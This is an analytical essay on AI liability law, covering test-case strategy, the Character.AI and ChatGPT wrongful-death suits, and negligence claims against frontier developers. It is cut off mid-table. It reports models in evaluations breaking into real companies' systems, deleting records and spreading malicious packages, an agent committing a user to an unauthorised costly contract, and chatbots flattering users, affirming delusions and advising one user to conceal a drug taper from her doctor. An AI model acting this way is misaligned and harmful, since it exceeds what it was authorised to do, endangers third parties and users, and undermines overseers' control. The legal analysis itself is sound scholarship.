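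The NAACP also had to overcome an existing precedent, *Plessy*. To model this, Dutz and colleagues assume that the high court's views have changed but its earlier rulings still stand. The court discards old rulings only when no flat boundary fits both them and a new decision, and then it discards as few as it can. A goal that meets the conditions above now takes at most 2d + 1 cases, which is five for two facts and 21 for ten. The litigator needs the extra cases because she can't predict which old rulings the court will discard, so she has to make it discard every one that conflicts with her goal.

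### How much survives in real courts

Dutz and colleagues concede that such a simple model may reveal nothing about American courts. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for the idea that outcomes follow similar earlier cases. It used 102,721 American civil cases to build and test forecasts of whether a plaintiff would win, lose or settle. The five most useful predictors all measured how often plaintiffs had won the most similar past cases. But only 61% of the forecasts were right, compared with 45% for guessing "settlement" every time.

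That is far from knowing f∗. Forecasters do better with the US Supreme Court. The model in Stiglitz's *The Predictable Court* (2026) correctly predicted 82% of the outcomes in the term that began in October 2024. But Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, tested four older language models on the next term and found that much of their accuracy in predicting individual justices came from the Court's usual ideological alignment. The models predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically charged cases that the Court resolved on narrow grounds. For cases involving AI developers, forecasters have hardly any record to learn from. The National Law Review lists at least four basic unsettled questions about chatbot liability that will probably reach appeals courts before 2030.

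A litigator who is unsure of f∗ should start with an easier win. If the high court's line is at 0.4 instead of 0.5, her case at 0.45 becomes a loss, and the lower courts' line can never pass 0.425. A win at 0.35 is safe either way, and combined with a loss at 1.0 it puts the lower courts' line at 0.675, only slightly short of her goal. The usual advice to open with a strong case therefore holds when the judges are hard to predict. A deliberate loss is harder to arrange, because the Supreme Court chooses its own cases and Stiglitz found very few on its docket that were sure losers for either side. She would have to take the 0.95 case to an appeals court that can't turn it away.

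Settlement can prevent the ruling the litigator wants. The developer at 0.45 expects to lose and can pay the plaintiff to drop the case, while the developer at 0.95 is happy to have a ruling. If only the second case is decided, the litigator loses it, and lower courts continue to find nobody liable.

The two-case result holds only if nobody else goes to court. After the litigator's win at 0.45 and loss at 0.95, a lower court will hold a developer at 0.60 liable. If that developer appeals, the high court will apply its own rule and reverse, and the line will drop from 0.70 to 0.525. Further appeals by both sides would push it towards 0.5. In *Learning the Law Together* (Cameron and Kornhauser, 2023), judges don't know the best rule at first and learn it from the cases they hear. The order of the cases affects how the law develops, but the law still converges on the best rule. *Algorithmic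 Learning Foundations for Common Law* (Hartline, Linna and colleagues, 2022) finds that errors persist in cases that settle because going to court costs more than it brings. The litigator's gains beyond f∗ would likewise survive as long as developers between 0.5 and 0.7 found it cheaper to pay than to appeal.

Her losses are a more serious worry, because opponents have their own reasons to seek rulings. *The Evolution of the Common Law with Strategic Litigants* (2025) finds that clearer law typically benefits defendants. They may therefore create test cases, while plaintiffs do better to settle or abandon theirs even when suing costs nothing. A developer who seeks a ruling at 0.55 is behaving as that theory predicts. If a state court made that ruling, the damage would at least be confined to one state.

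In the model, lower courts see only results, but real judges also give reasons. If the high court states in its opinion in the 0.45 case that the line is at 0.5, lower courts can apply it, and the loss at 0.95 achieves nothing. Valvoda, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *What About the Precedent*, compared how well the arguments and the facts of earlier cases predicted outcomes at the European Court of Human Rights, and found that the facts mattered more only under certain provisions. The high court may also notice what the litigator is doing. Baker and Biglaiser, in *A Model of Cause Lawyering*, find that intense advocates prefer to ask for a series of small steps, and that a Supreme Court facing such advocates is more likely to issue doctrine that constrains lower courts. Planning the cases together still makes sense when judges explain their decisions, but the litigator has to consider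 what the judges might write as well as who wins.

Precautions don't really come as a number between 0 and 1, and lawyers spend much of their time arguing about which earlier case is the closest. The scale also leaves out some facts that sway judges. Shahshahani, in *Hard Cases Make Bad Law*, models courts that distort the law to avoid a hardship the doctrine doesn't take into account, most often when the case is important or close to the border of legality. Litigators can exploit this by choosing such cases. A bereaved family might win at 0.55, where the developer should win under f∗, and the developer would then lose the ruling that would have kept the line at 0.525.

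## Presenting chatbot harm as a defective product

A Character.AI chatbot sent Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son sexual messages and messages about suicide. Her lawyers sued over the messages, but they also argued that the chatbot's maker, Character Technologies, had designed a defective app because it didn't confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems, and had its characters stutter and write "uhm" as if they were human. The families now suing OpenAI rely mainly on arguments about design, because there are four strong defences to a complaint about a chatbot's words.

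Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) generally protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. Users don't write a chatbot's answers, so the law may not cover those answers. The family of Tiru Chabba, who was killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, makes this argument against OpenAI, according to Law Commentary's *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged Role of ChatGPT in Deadly Florida State University*. A developer could reply that its model only recombines what other people have written. Even if a court accepted that reply, the family could still argue that the chatbot's design was defective. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let the parents of two boys killed in a speeding car sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed, because Snap had built the filter itself.

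A company that loses this argument early may have to wait years to appeal. In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Judge Nguyen (2026) dismissed Meta's immediate appeal of a trial judge's decision to deny it Section 230 immunity on several claims. The August 2026 ruling binds federal trial courts in California, where many developers are based. It lets plaintiffs' cases proceed but delays the appellate ruling that a test case needs.

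The First Amendment limits damages for speech as well as laws against it. Courts have rejected similar suits over other media on First Amendment grounds for decades, according to the free-speech group FIRE's case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. A missing age check doesn't express an idea, so a judge can call it a defect without deciding what a chatbot may write.

Developers also argue that a chatbot is a service. Strict product liability, which doesn't require the plaintiff to prove carelessness, applies only to products, and courts generally don't count words or ideas as products. They have refused, for example, to apply strict liability to the Dungeons & Dragons rulebooks. But courts distinguish ideas from whatever delivers them. In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a plaintiff hit by a Lyft driver blamed the design of the Lyft app for distracting the driver, but didn't object to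 any information in it. The Florida trial judge held that the app was a product.

Finally, the developer can argue that the user caused the harm. Courts hesitate to hold one person liable for another's suicide or crime. Plaintiffs answer that the developer designed the chatbot to make people depend on it, and that the user's actions were a foreseeable result of that design.

In California, a plaintiff can prove that a product's design was defective in either of two ways, which the state's Supreme Court set out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). She can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. Or she can show that the design caused her injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

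### What the judge decided in *Garcia*

Garcia sued in October 2024. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims (*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, 2025). As is usual on a motion to dismiss, the judge made no finding about why the boy died.

She held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that Garcia was suing over defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She classed the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide as content, and the alleged defects as design: the missing age check, the missing reporting tools, the human mannerisms and users' inability to screen out indecent material. But she reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

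That last step could help plaintiffs a great deal, because if a missing age check makes a company liable for everything a child then reads, the exclusion of "ideas or expressions" excludes very little. A stricter judge might let the jury consider the age check but tell it to ignore the messages. The mannerisms are the hardest item to classify because they consist of the chatbot's words. The same is true of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user, which is central to the suits against OpenAI. Conway's distinction therefore works better for features built around a model, such as age checks and parental controls, than for behavior the model learned in training, which matters more to people worried about advanced AI.

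Conway left the free-speech question open, writing that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech at this stage. She agreed that Character Technologies could invoke its users' right to receive speech, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller invoke the rights of young men who wanted to buy beer. But the company still had to show that the output was speech. Its lawyers compared the chatbot to video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects, without explaining what made them alike. Conway borrowed a question from Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked in a 2024 case whether any person makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves decisions to a language model. FIRE calls Conway's analysis cursory.

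Conway was more definite about negligence. Garcia's lawyers conceded that the company never had physical custody or control of her son. They argued that its control over the app gave it a duty to him, but Conway noted that they cited no authority for that. Under Florida law, however, anyone who creates a general and foreseeable risk owes a duty to reduce it if they can control it. Garcia alleged that the company created such a risk by releasing the app to the public. This duty doesn't depend on whether the app is a product. A California judge drew the same distinction in the coordinated social media cases when she ruled that the platforms were not products but let a negligence claim go ahead. Plaintiffs can therefore still win if a court decides that an app isn't a product, though they may have to prove that the company was careless.

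Conway also allowed claims against Google, which Garcia accused of supplying part of the underlying technology and of knowingly helping a company that sold a defective product. Conway dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the alleged conduct was aimed at Garcia's son and Garcia had not witnessed it. She did not rule on Section 230.

Several accounts of the order go further than Conway did. Mealey's *Judge* (2025) reported that a chatbot is a product under Florida law and that its output is not protected speech. *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), by Garcia's own lawyers at Tech Justice Law Project, described the core issue as whether the language model itself was defective, but Conway's holding was about the app. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* reported the holding's limit correctly. A lawyer who cites *Garcia* for the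 broader reading can expect opposing counsel to quote the order's limiting language.

The defendants rejected the claims. Character.AI pointed to its safety features, some of which it had announced on the day Garcia sued, and a Google spokesperson said that Google had not designed or managed any part of the app, according to ABC News' *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*. In the same article, Lyrissa Lidsky, a law professor at the University of Florida, called the suit a potential test case. Character Technologies sought an early appeal, but Conway refused permission in July 2025, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The parties settled six months later, so the most cited ruling on chatbots as products is a preliminary decision by one trial judge.

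### Twelve cases before one judge

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called it the first suit of its kind against the company. Tech Justice Law helped prepare the suit, drawing largely on lessons from *Garcia*. In their complaint, the Raines blame "deliberate design choices" and allege that OpenAI gave GPT-4o features intended to make users psychologically dependent.

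By the parents' own account, ChatGPT sometimes urged Adam to call a helpline or tell someone how he felt, and he found ways around its safeguards. According to The Shortcut's *OpenAI is being sued for wrongful death, as ChatGPT is blamed*, OpenAI said that the safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. The company presumably meant this as an explanation, but it also supports a design claim, because a recurring weakness in long conversations is easier to present as a defect than one bad answer.

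Seven more suits followed on 6 November, four in Los Angeles and three in San Francisco. Eight days later the lawyers behind them petitioned for coordination, a California procedure that puts related cases from different counties before a single judge. The petition and the resulting order are both in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The petition covered the seven new cases and *Raine*:

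| User | Age | Alleged harm | County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine | 16 | Death | San Francisco |
| Amaurie Lacey | 17 | Death | San Francisco |
| Zane Shamblin | 23 | Death | Los Angeles |
| Joshua Enneking | 26 or 32 (the petition gives both) | Death | San Francisco |
| Joe Ceccanti | 48 | Death | Los Angeles |
| Jacob Irwin | 30 | Delusions and suicidal thoughts | San Francisco |
| Hannah Madden | 32 | Delusions and suicidal thoughts | Los Angeles |
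| Allan Brooks | 48 | Delusions | Los Angeles |

All eight plaintiffs blame GPT-4o for harm in or after April 2025, and they object to the same features. ChatGPT remembered intimate details, imitated human empathy, mirrored and affirmed users' emotions, kept conversations going, and was available at any hour. The lawyers used nearly the same phrase, "AI-related delusional disorder", to describe what happened to a 16-year-old boy and to a 48-year-old man. The similar wording made sense because the petition was meant to show that the cases belonged together.

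A jury might see the eight cases differently. A parent can say that OpenAI should have warned her about the product her child was using, while Brooks has to explain why a 48-year-old man needed protection from a conversation. In four of the suits over deaths, the families allege that OpenAI broke the California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. The Raines do not make that claim, and it would make no sense for the three plaintiffs who survived. A ruling that ChatGPT should have checked Adam Raine's age would not help Brooks. All eight cases would benefit from a ruling that GPT-4o was defective because it flattered its users, but Conway's distinction works worst for that kind of design claim.

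OpenAI supported the petition, but the Raines and First County Bank opposed it. The bank represents the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son killed her after spending hundreds of hours with ChatGPT. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition on 3 February 2026. His order covers 12 cases, the original eight and four later ones. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13, probably including one that Murphy left out because he had no evidence that its lawyers had given proper notice.

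Coordination has advantages for plaintiffs. The petitioners expected to question at least 20 OpenAI employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses, and to review terabytes of documents. Few families could pay for that alone. Evidence that the same features preceded similar breakdowns in a dozen people is also more persuasive than evidence about one person, whom OpenAI could describe as already unwell. Appeals in all the cases can go to the same court of appeal, whose published decisions bind trial judges throughout California. Each plaintiff still has a separate claim, and the judge can hold separate trials.

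The Raines had more to lose than the others because they had sued ten weeks before the November plaintiffs, over the death of a child, and could hope to reach a jury first. Murphy's order stopped all 12 cases until another judge took over. In August 2026, almost a year after the Raines sued, Judge Ethan Schulman approved four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). He warned them to work together without "undue disagreement or delay". A campaigner who had picked *Raine* as the ideal test case would now need those lawyers to agree that it should go first, and the judge to allow it. A bad ruling in a weaker case could also damage *Raine* before it reached a jury.

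The petitioners listed easier settlement among the benefits of coordination. In their experience, mass injury cases rarely settle unless a court groups them first. They thought it was too early to say whether these cases would settle, but if they did, one agreement could end a dozen possible test cases at once. OpenAI may have had this in mind when it supported coordination, though it also had a simpler reason, which was to avoid defending the same product before judges in several counties.

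Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more suits in San Francisco on 14 October and expect them to join the existing group, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

### When the user harms someone else

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate's suit is among the 12 coordinated cases. His estate sued separately in federal court in December 2025, in *Lyons v. OpenAI*. His estate alleges in its complaint, quoted by Courthouse News, that ChatGPT told him he was not crazy and convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him.

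Adams was an innocent victim who had no part in the conversations, but her estate has to show that OpenAI is responsible for her son's crime. Soelberg is much less sympathetic, but he was the customer, so his lawyers can argue from the consumer's side. They write that no reasonable consumer would expect a chatbot to validate a user's paranoid delusions, which follows the wording of the first *Barker* test almost exactly.

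In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg let *Lyons* go ahead alongside the state case. He wrote that OpenAI's lawyers "repeatedly misstate the law" on when a federal court must step aside, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported. His reasoning, which matters for later cases, was that a duty to warn depends on which dangers the company knew about, and OpenAI might have known that ChatGPT could encourage self-harm without knowing that it could encourage violence against others. The two estates could therefore get different results from the same conversations. Seeborg did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product, or whether speech rights or Section 230 protect it.

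The Florida State University suits are a harder test of the link between a chatbot and a crime. Phoenix Ikner, who is charged with the April 2025 shooting that killed two people, had exchanged thousands of messages with ChatGPT. He has pleaded not guilty. The family of Chabba, one of the victims, sued in Tallahassee in May 2026 for product liability, failure to warn and gross negligence, among other claims. They allege that the chatbot helped Ikner with the logistics and elaborated on his delusions to keep him talking (Gold, 2026, *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim's family alleges in new lawsuit*). Two injured students have also sued.

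OpenAI replied that ChatGPT gave factual answers, using information widely available to the public, and did not encourage anything illegal. It also said that after the shooting it identified Ikner's likely account and gave it to the police, as reported in CNA's *Family of Florida mass shooting victim sues OpenAI in US court* (2026). This is a stronger answer than the company has in the suicide cases. Knowing when a student union is busiest is harmless to almost everyone who asks, and such a fact falls squarely within the "ideas or expressions" that Conway excluded. An older case, *James v. Meow Media* (2002), also favours OpenAI. A federal appeals court refused to treat the ideas in video games, films and websites as products after a plaintiff blamed them for killings by a customer.

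The plaintiffs therefore concentrate on what OpenAI failed to build. WTXL's *FSU shooting victims sue OpenAI, Sam Altman over ChatGPT's alleged role* reported the students' claim that ChatGPT was supposed to send human reviewers conversations that suggested imminent violence, but failed to "connect the dots" about Ikner. A failed alarm looks much more like a defective product than a correct answer does. But this argument has a drawback that the age-check argument lacks. A chatbot has to monitor its users closely to notice a pattern across thousands of messages, and a more sensitive alarm would send more innocent people's private conversations to reviewers or the police. A court weighing risks against benefits would have to consider those people too.

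OpenAI has attacked these suits in stages:

- In September it argued that it could not have known what the shooter was planning and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him (Curley (2026), in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).
- In October it asked the court to dismiss three suits. It argued that a chatbot isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information, and that ChatGPT isn't a product and in any case isn't defective, as Field (2026) reported.
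- In November, after the plaintiffs had amended their complaints, it moved to dismiss again, on the ground that established law doesn't recognise their claims (Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

Free speech is also in dispute. *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* (Capriel, 2026) reports that a widow told the court in October that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI. If the judge applies Florida law, *Garcia* will be the closest precedent, but it won't be binding. The plaintiffs' best chance may be Conway's reasoning about duty, since OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public and controls its safeguards. But Conway was writing about a danger to the person using the app, and a judge could easily find that someone else's crime is too remote.

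### OpenAI's own rulebook as evidence

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, had epilepsy and worried that her medication was affecting her speech in job interviews. In January 2026 she asked ChatGPT about reducing the dose. The chatbot first recommended medical supervision. According to her parents, it then wrote a plan for stopping the drug in about 25 days, advised her not to tell her doctor, and explained away symptoms that may have been seizures. She died in February, and her parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 27 October.

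The parents' most original argument uses the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rulebook for how its models should behave. According to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, users cannot override the Spec's rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but its guidance against regulated medical advice has less authority. The parents infer that OpenAI "knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed" and chose to protect copyright more firmly. A plaintiff in a design case usually has to pay an expert to testify that a safer design was possible. Here OpenAI had published some of the evidence itself, so the parents could cite it before discovery.

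The argument also concerns how OpenAI ranked its rules rather than particular messages. People chose that ranking and wrote it down, so the argument answers Barrett's question about who is making the choice better than a complaint about sycophancy does. OpenAI could still say that deciding what a chatbot should discuss is an expressive choice that the First Amendment protects.

However, it proves less than it seems to, because a firm written rule works only if the model follows it. ChatGPT did begin by recommending medical supervision, so the problem may have been that it abandoned a good answer as the conversation went on, a weakness OpenAI admitted after Adam Raine's death. Moving medical advice higher in the rulebook would not necessarily have fixed that. A rule against all medical advice would also take away something many people use, since more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT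 about health and wellness. The parents would do better to propose a narrower rule, such as one against writing a schedule for stopping anti-seizure drugs, which would have very little effect on other users.

The parents also have to prove that the advice killed their daughter. The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which can also happen to people who are taking their medicine. Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o's alleged role in woman's death* (2026) reported that the level of the drug in her blood was about a fifth of the normal minimum, which supports the parents' account but doesn't prove it. OpenAI can argue that she chose to stop the drug and refused a blood test. Her parents can point to the chat logs, in which the chatbot allegedly praised the refusal.

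They also accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence, according to International Business Times UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* (2026). Soelberg's estate makes the same accusation about psychology. The charge obviously appeals to a jury, but it fits awkwardly with the rest of the case, which treats ChatGPT as a product, because a doctor's advice is a service. American plaintiffs may plead inconsistent theories and see which survives, but these two give OpenAI's lawyers an easy argument for a motion to dismiss.

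OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said that ChatGPT should not replace professional care. It added that Wan was using a model it has since withdrawn, and that newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent help. Pointing to these changes could hurt the company at trial. In an ordinary negligence case, California's rules of evidence stop a plaintiff from using later safety improvements to prove fault, but the state's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that this protection does not apply to strict product liability. If ChatGPT is a product, Wan's parents can try to show the jury what OpenAI changed after she died.

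## What negligence law asks of a frontier developer and which risks escape it

A design-defect claim needs a product that somebody sold or distributed. ChatGPT may qualify, but a model that escapes from a laboratory test or that a thief copies from the developer's servers does not. Negligence covers both, because it applies to almost anything a company does carelessly. This is partly why Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), wants courts to rely mainly on negligence in cases against frontier developers. He is probably in a minority among scholars of AI liability, many of whom prefer rules that don't depend on fault.

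### The four elements

Suppose a criminal gets a model to write ransomware, which locks a victim's computers until the victim pays. The ransomware shuts down a hospital, an ambulance has to drive to the next town, and the patient inside dies. Her family sues the model's developer for negligence and must prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

Everyone owes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property, so it doesn't matter that the patient never used the model. The criminal's involvement is the obstacle, because courts usually excuse a defendant if somebody else's misuse was unforeseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that developers' own warnings about misuse help to show that it was foreseeable. But some courts have shielded gun makers even from suits over foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought such liability would be bad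 for society. Ramakrishnan would also let judges dismiss many misuse claims early. He finds it implausible, for example, that the developer of a model that is excellent at teaching programming should pay for what thieves steal with the skills they learned from it.

To prove breach, the family must identify something a reasonably careful developer would have done differently, such as testing whether the model would write ransomware.

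Causation is harder to prove. The family must show that the criminal used this model rather than a competitor's, and that he couldn't have committed the crime without it. They must also connect the death to the developer's breach. If the developer tested too little, they must show that more testing would have led it to add a safeguard or withhold the model. The law professor Gabriel Weil expects causation to make many claims difficult, because nobody can trace a harmful answer through the workings of a model.

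Ramakrishnan replies that judges often relax the rule when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a patient took twice the maximum dose of a drug and developed a rare, fatal lung disease. Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. This inference would help the family link the missing tests to the harm, but it would not help them show which model the criminal used.

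The injury must also be a foreseeable result of the breach, which is hard to show when an agent acts alone for hours. Yao (2026) points out in *Acting with AI* that neither the developer nor the user can predict the particular steps an agent will take. A court can avoid this problem by asking only whether an accident of that general kind was foreseeable. Yao accepts that this helps establish a duty but says it doesn't settle how to divide the blame between developer and user. Yao would judge developers partly by whether their agents confirm important steps with the user and keep a log that a court can read.

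Finally, the family must have suffered a kind of damage that negligence law recognises, such as death, injury or damage to property. Financial loss alone usually doesn't qualify, so a supplier that lost a week's orders from the hospital would get nothing.

This gap will matter more as agents start to spend money. Yao recounts how Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a sponsorship, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. A negligence claim against the developer would probably fail even if he could prove carelessness. Ramakrishnan calls such gaps "remedial black holes". He wants courts to recognise a duty not to carelessly release agents that might do something that would be fraud, or another intentional wrong, if a human did it.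 A rash sponsorship deal isn't fraud, so Heyneman would need courts to go further and cover agents that botch contracts, which Ramakrishnan suggests only tentatively.

### Proving what reasonable care required

Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test of breach in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), after a barge with nobody aboard broke loose and sank. A company is negligent if it leaves out a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent on average. In symbols, the law requires the precaution if

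B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Precautions rarely remove a risk completely, so P is best read as the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability.

Suppose a safety measure costs $20 million and cuts the chance of a $50 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. On average it prevents 0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million of harm, more than the measure costs, so a developer that omits it is negligent.

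Jurors rarely see this formula. Under California's standard instruction, they decide what a reasonably careful person would have done, and nobody can yet measure P for a frontier model with any precision. Lawyers therefore argue breach largely with evidence of what the developer knew and what its competitors were doing.

Hand had already addressed industry custom in a 1932 decision, cited in *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), against the owner of a tugboat with no working radio receiver. Going without one was common practice, but a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. So a developer can't defend itself merely by showing that its rivals are equally careless, though falling short of what they do is strong evidence of negligence.

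Kierans and colleagues conclude that voluntary standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency NIST, already carry legal force. This slightly overstates their effect. A jury can't use an instruction to document risks to decide how many weeks of testing a model needs, so the family would still need an expert to say so.

A developer's own safety framework can be more specific. California now requires the largest developers to publish one that covers catastrophic risks. If a developer promises to test every model for help with ransomware and then releases one untested, the family's lawyers can show the jury the promise. American courts generally treat a company's own rules as evidence of reasonable care rather than as the legal standard, partly because companies would otherwise write weaker rules. Breaking a safety statute is worse for the defendant, since courts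 may treat it as conclusive proof of a failure to take reasonable care.

A developer's safety testing can help either side in a lawsuit. In court filings that Ramakrishnan cites, Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI compressed months of safety evaluation for GPT-4o into a week. OpenAI answered that the model had passed thorough testing, including on users' mental health, and pointed to its published scorecard. If a company's tests reveal a serious danger and it releases the model anyway, the plaintiff may also be able to claim punitive damages.

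### A claim over the 2026 break-ins

In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues imagined a computer worm, written by a model, that escapes from a developer's test and damages millions of machines. In 2026 models broke into outside companies' systems during tests, though on a far smaller scale. After OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face in July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its test runs. It reported three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and identified a fourth in August.

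In each test, a Claude model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises. In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, extracted credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic added in its September follow-up that the model had deleted records.

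In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get into its database.

Suppose the company with the unlucky name sues Anthropic in California. Duty should be easier to prove than in the hospital case, because no criminal acted between the developer and the harm. Anthropic itself told a model to attack computers. Anthropic could argue that Irregular shares the blame, and a jury can divide fault between them.

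The plaintiff also has good evidence of breach. Anthropic lists precautions that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, including checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs in real time. Checking the connections would have been a small burden compared with the damage a hacking model can do, so the Hand formula favours the plaintiff. Anthropic's earlier reports on its models also described milder forms of the same recklessness, which suggests it knew of the danger. The plaintiff couldn't use Anthropic's later safety improvements to prove fault, but many American courts admit a company's analysis of what went wrong.

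Anthropic's best defense is probably that it chose a reasonable precaution, a sealed environment, which failed because of an honest misunderstanding. It also had a reason to switch off the usual safeguards, since it wanted to measure what the model could do. But a reasonable company would check more carefully that the environment was sealed if the model was more dangerous without safeguards.

On causation, Anthropic has written that the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended, which strongly supports a plaintiff's case. Its researchers also produced evidence that courts almost never get, by rerunning the models from points within the incidents and changing what the models saw. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when they added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 largely carried on until they gave it unambiguous evidence that it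 was on the real internet. The first company therefore has a stronger claim than the security company that clearer instructions would have prevented the harm. These experiments partly answer Weil's worry about opaque models, though a plaintiff would need discovery to run its own.

The company's claim is weakest on damage. Deleted records may count as harm to property, but if the company's losses are mostly the cost of investigating the break-in and changing passwords, it may recover nothing. Ramakrishnan uses almost exactly this example, and cites *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), in which California's highest court rejected a claim over unwanted emails that had not damaged or impaired Intel's computers. Federal law forbids unauthorised access to computers, but it is aimed at people who break in on purpose. To compensate the company, a court would have to draw on that law to create a new duty for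 developers. Anthropic could also ask the court to reduce damages if the company had used weak passwords, which Anthropic's models exploited in some of the attacks.

The next case may involve internet access that was given deliberately rather than through a mistake in the settings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a separate test, and that the model took unauthorised actions there. A victim would have to argue that giving it access was unreasonable, and the first defendant would be a government body.

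### Letting the behaviour prove the breach

Few plaintiffs can rely on a report in which the developer explains its own mistakes, so most need experts. Ramakrishnan doubts that plaintiffs can always find them. Former employees of the frontier developers founded many of the leading organisations that test models. Some of these founders may still own shares in those developers, and their organisations depend on the developers for access.

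He therefore proposes a "behavioral malfunction" doctrine. If a plaintiff shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, the judge should send the case to the jury, which may find the developer negligent without further evidence of breach. In a stronger version, the developer loses unless it proves it was careful. The plaintiff still has to prove causation and damage. The doctrine extends an old rule called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer carelessness when, for example, a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by.

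The result depends on what counts as a malfunction. Ramakrishnan suggests that courts could ask whether the behaviour would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it, or whether it violates a clear expectation of safety. A chatbot that urges a teenager to kill himself malfunctions under either test. A chatbot that gives a plausible but wrong diagnosis does not, so the patient would have to prove carelessness in the usual way. The break-ins are harder to classify because hacking a stranger's database is a crime for a person, but Anthropic had told the model to hack something.

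The proposal has a drawback for strategic litigators, because a plaintiff who can win without investigating the developer has less reason to expose how it tests its models. Ramakrishnan thinks most will investigate anyway, because evidence of egregious conduct brings punitive damages. That seems right for cases that go to trial. But the doctrine would also make early settlements larger, and a plaintiff who accepts one will never see the developer's documents.

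### When the harm is bigger than the company

A plaintiff who wins a negligence judgment can collect only what the defendant can pay. Character.AI, the company that Megan Garcia sued, was once valued at more than $1 billion but declared bankruptcy in October 2026 (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026). In December a buyer won its platform with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval (Character.AI, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). A bankruptcy filing halts most lawsuits against the company, and people with injury claims usually get a share only after secured lenders have taken theirs. One large verdict could exceed the winning bid, so an AI company can run out of money long before it causes a catastrophe.

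Now suppose the developer considering the $20 million measure can pay at most $10 billion. Cutting the risk of a $50 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points still saves society $50 million on average, but it saves the company only 0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million. If the company has to pay after every disaster regardless of fault, it saves money by omitting the measure.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives such a company a better incentive, because a developer that takes the measure may escape liability altogether. How much this helps depends on how courts treat causation. Suppose the measure cuts the risk from 0.5% to 0.4%:

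| Liability rule | Expected payment without the measure | Expected payment with it | Saving from a $20 million measure |
|---|---|---|---|
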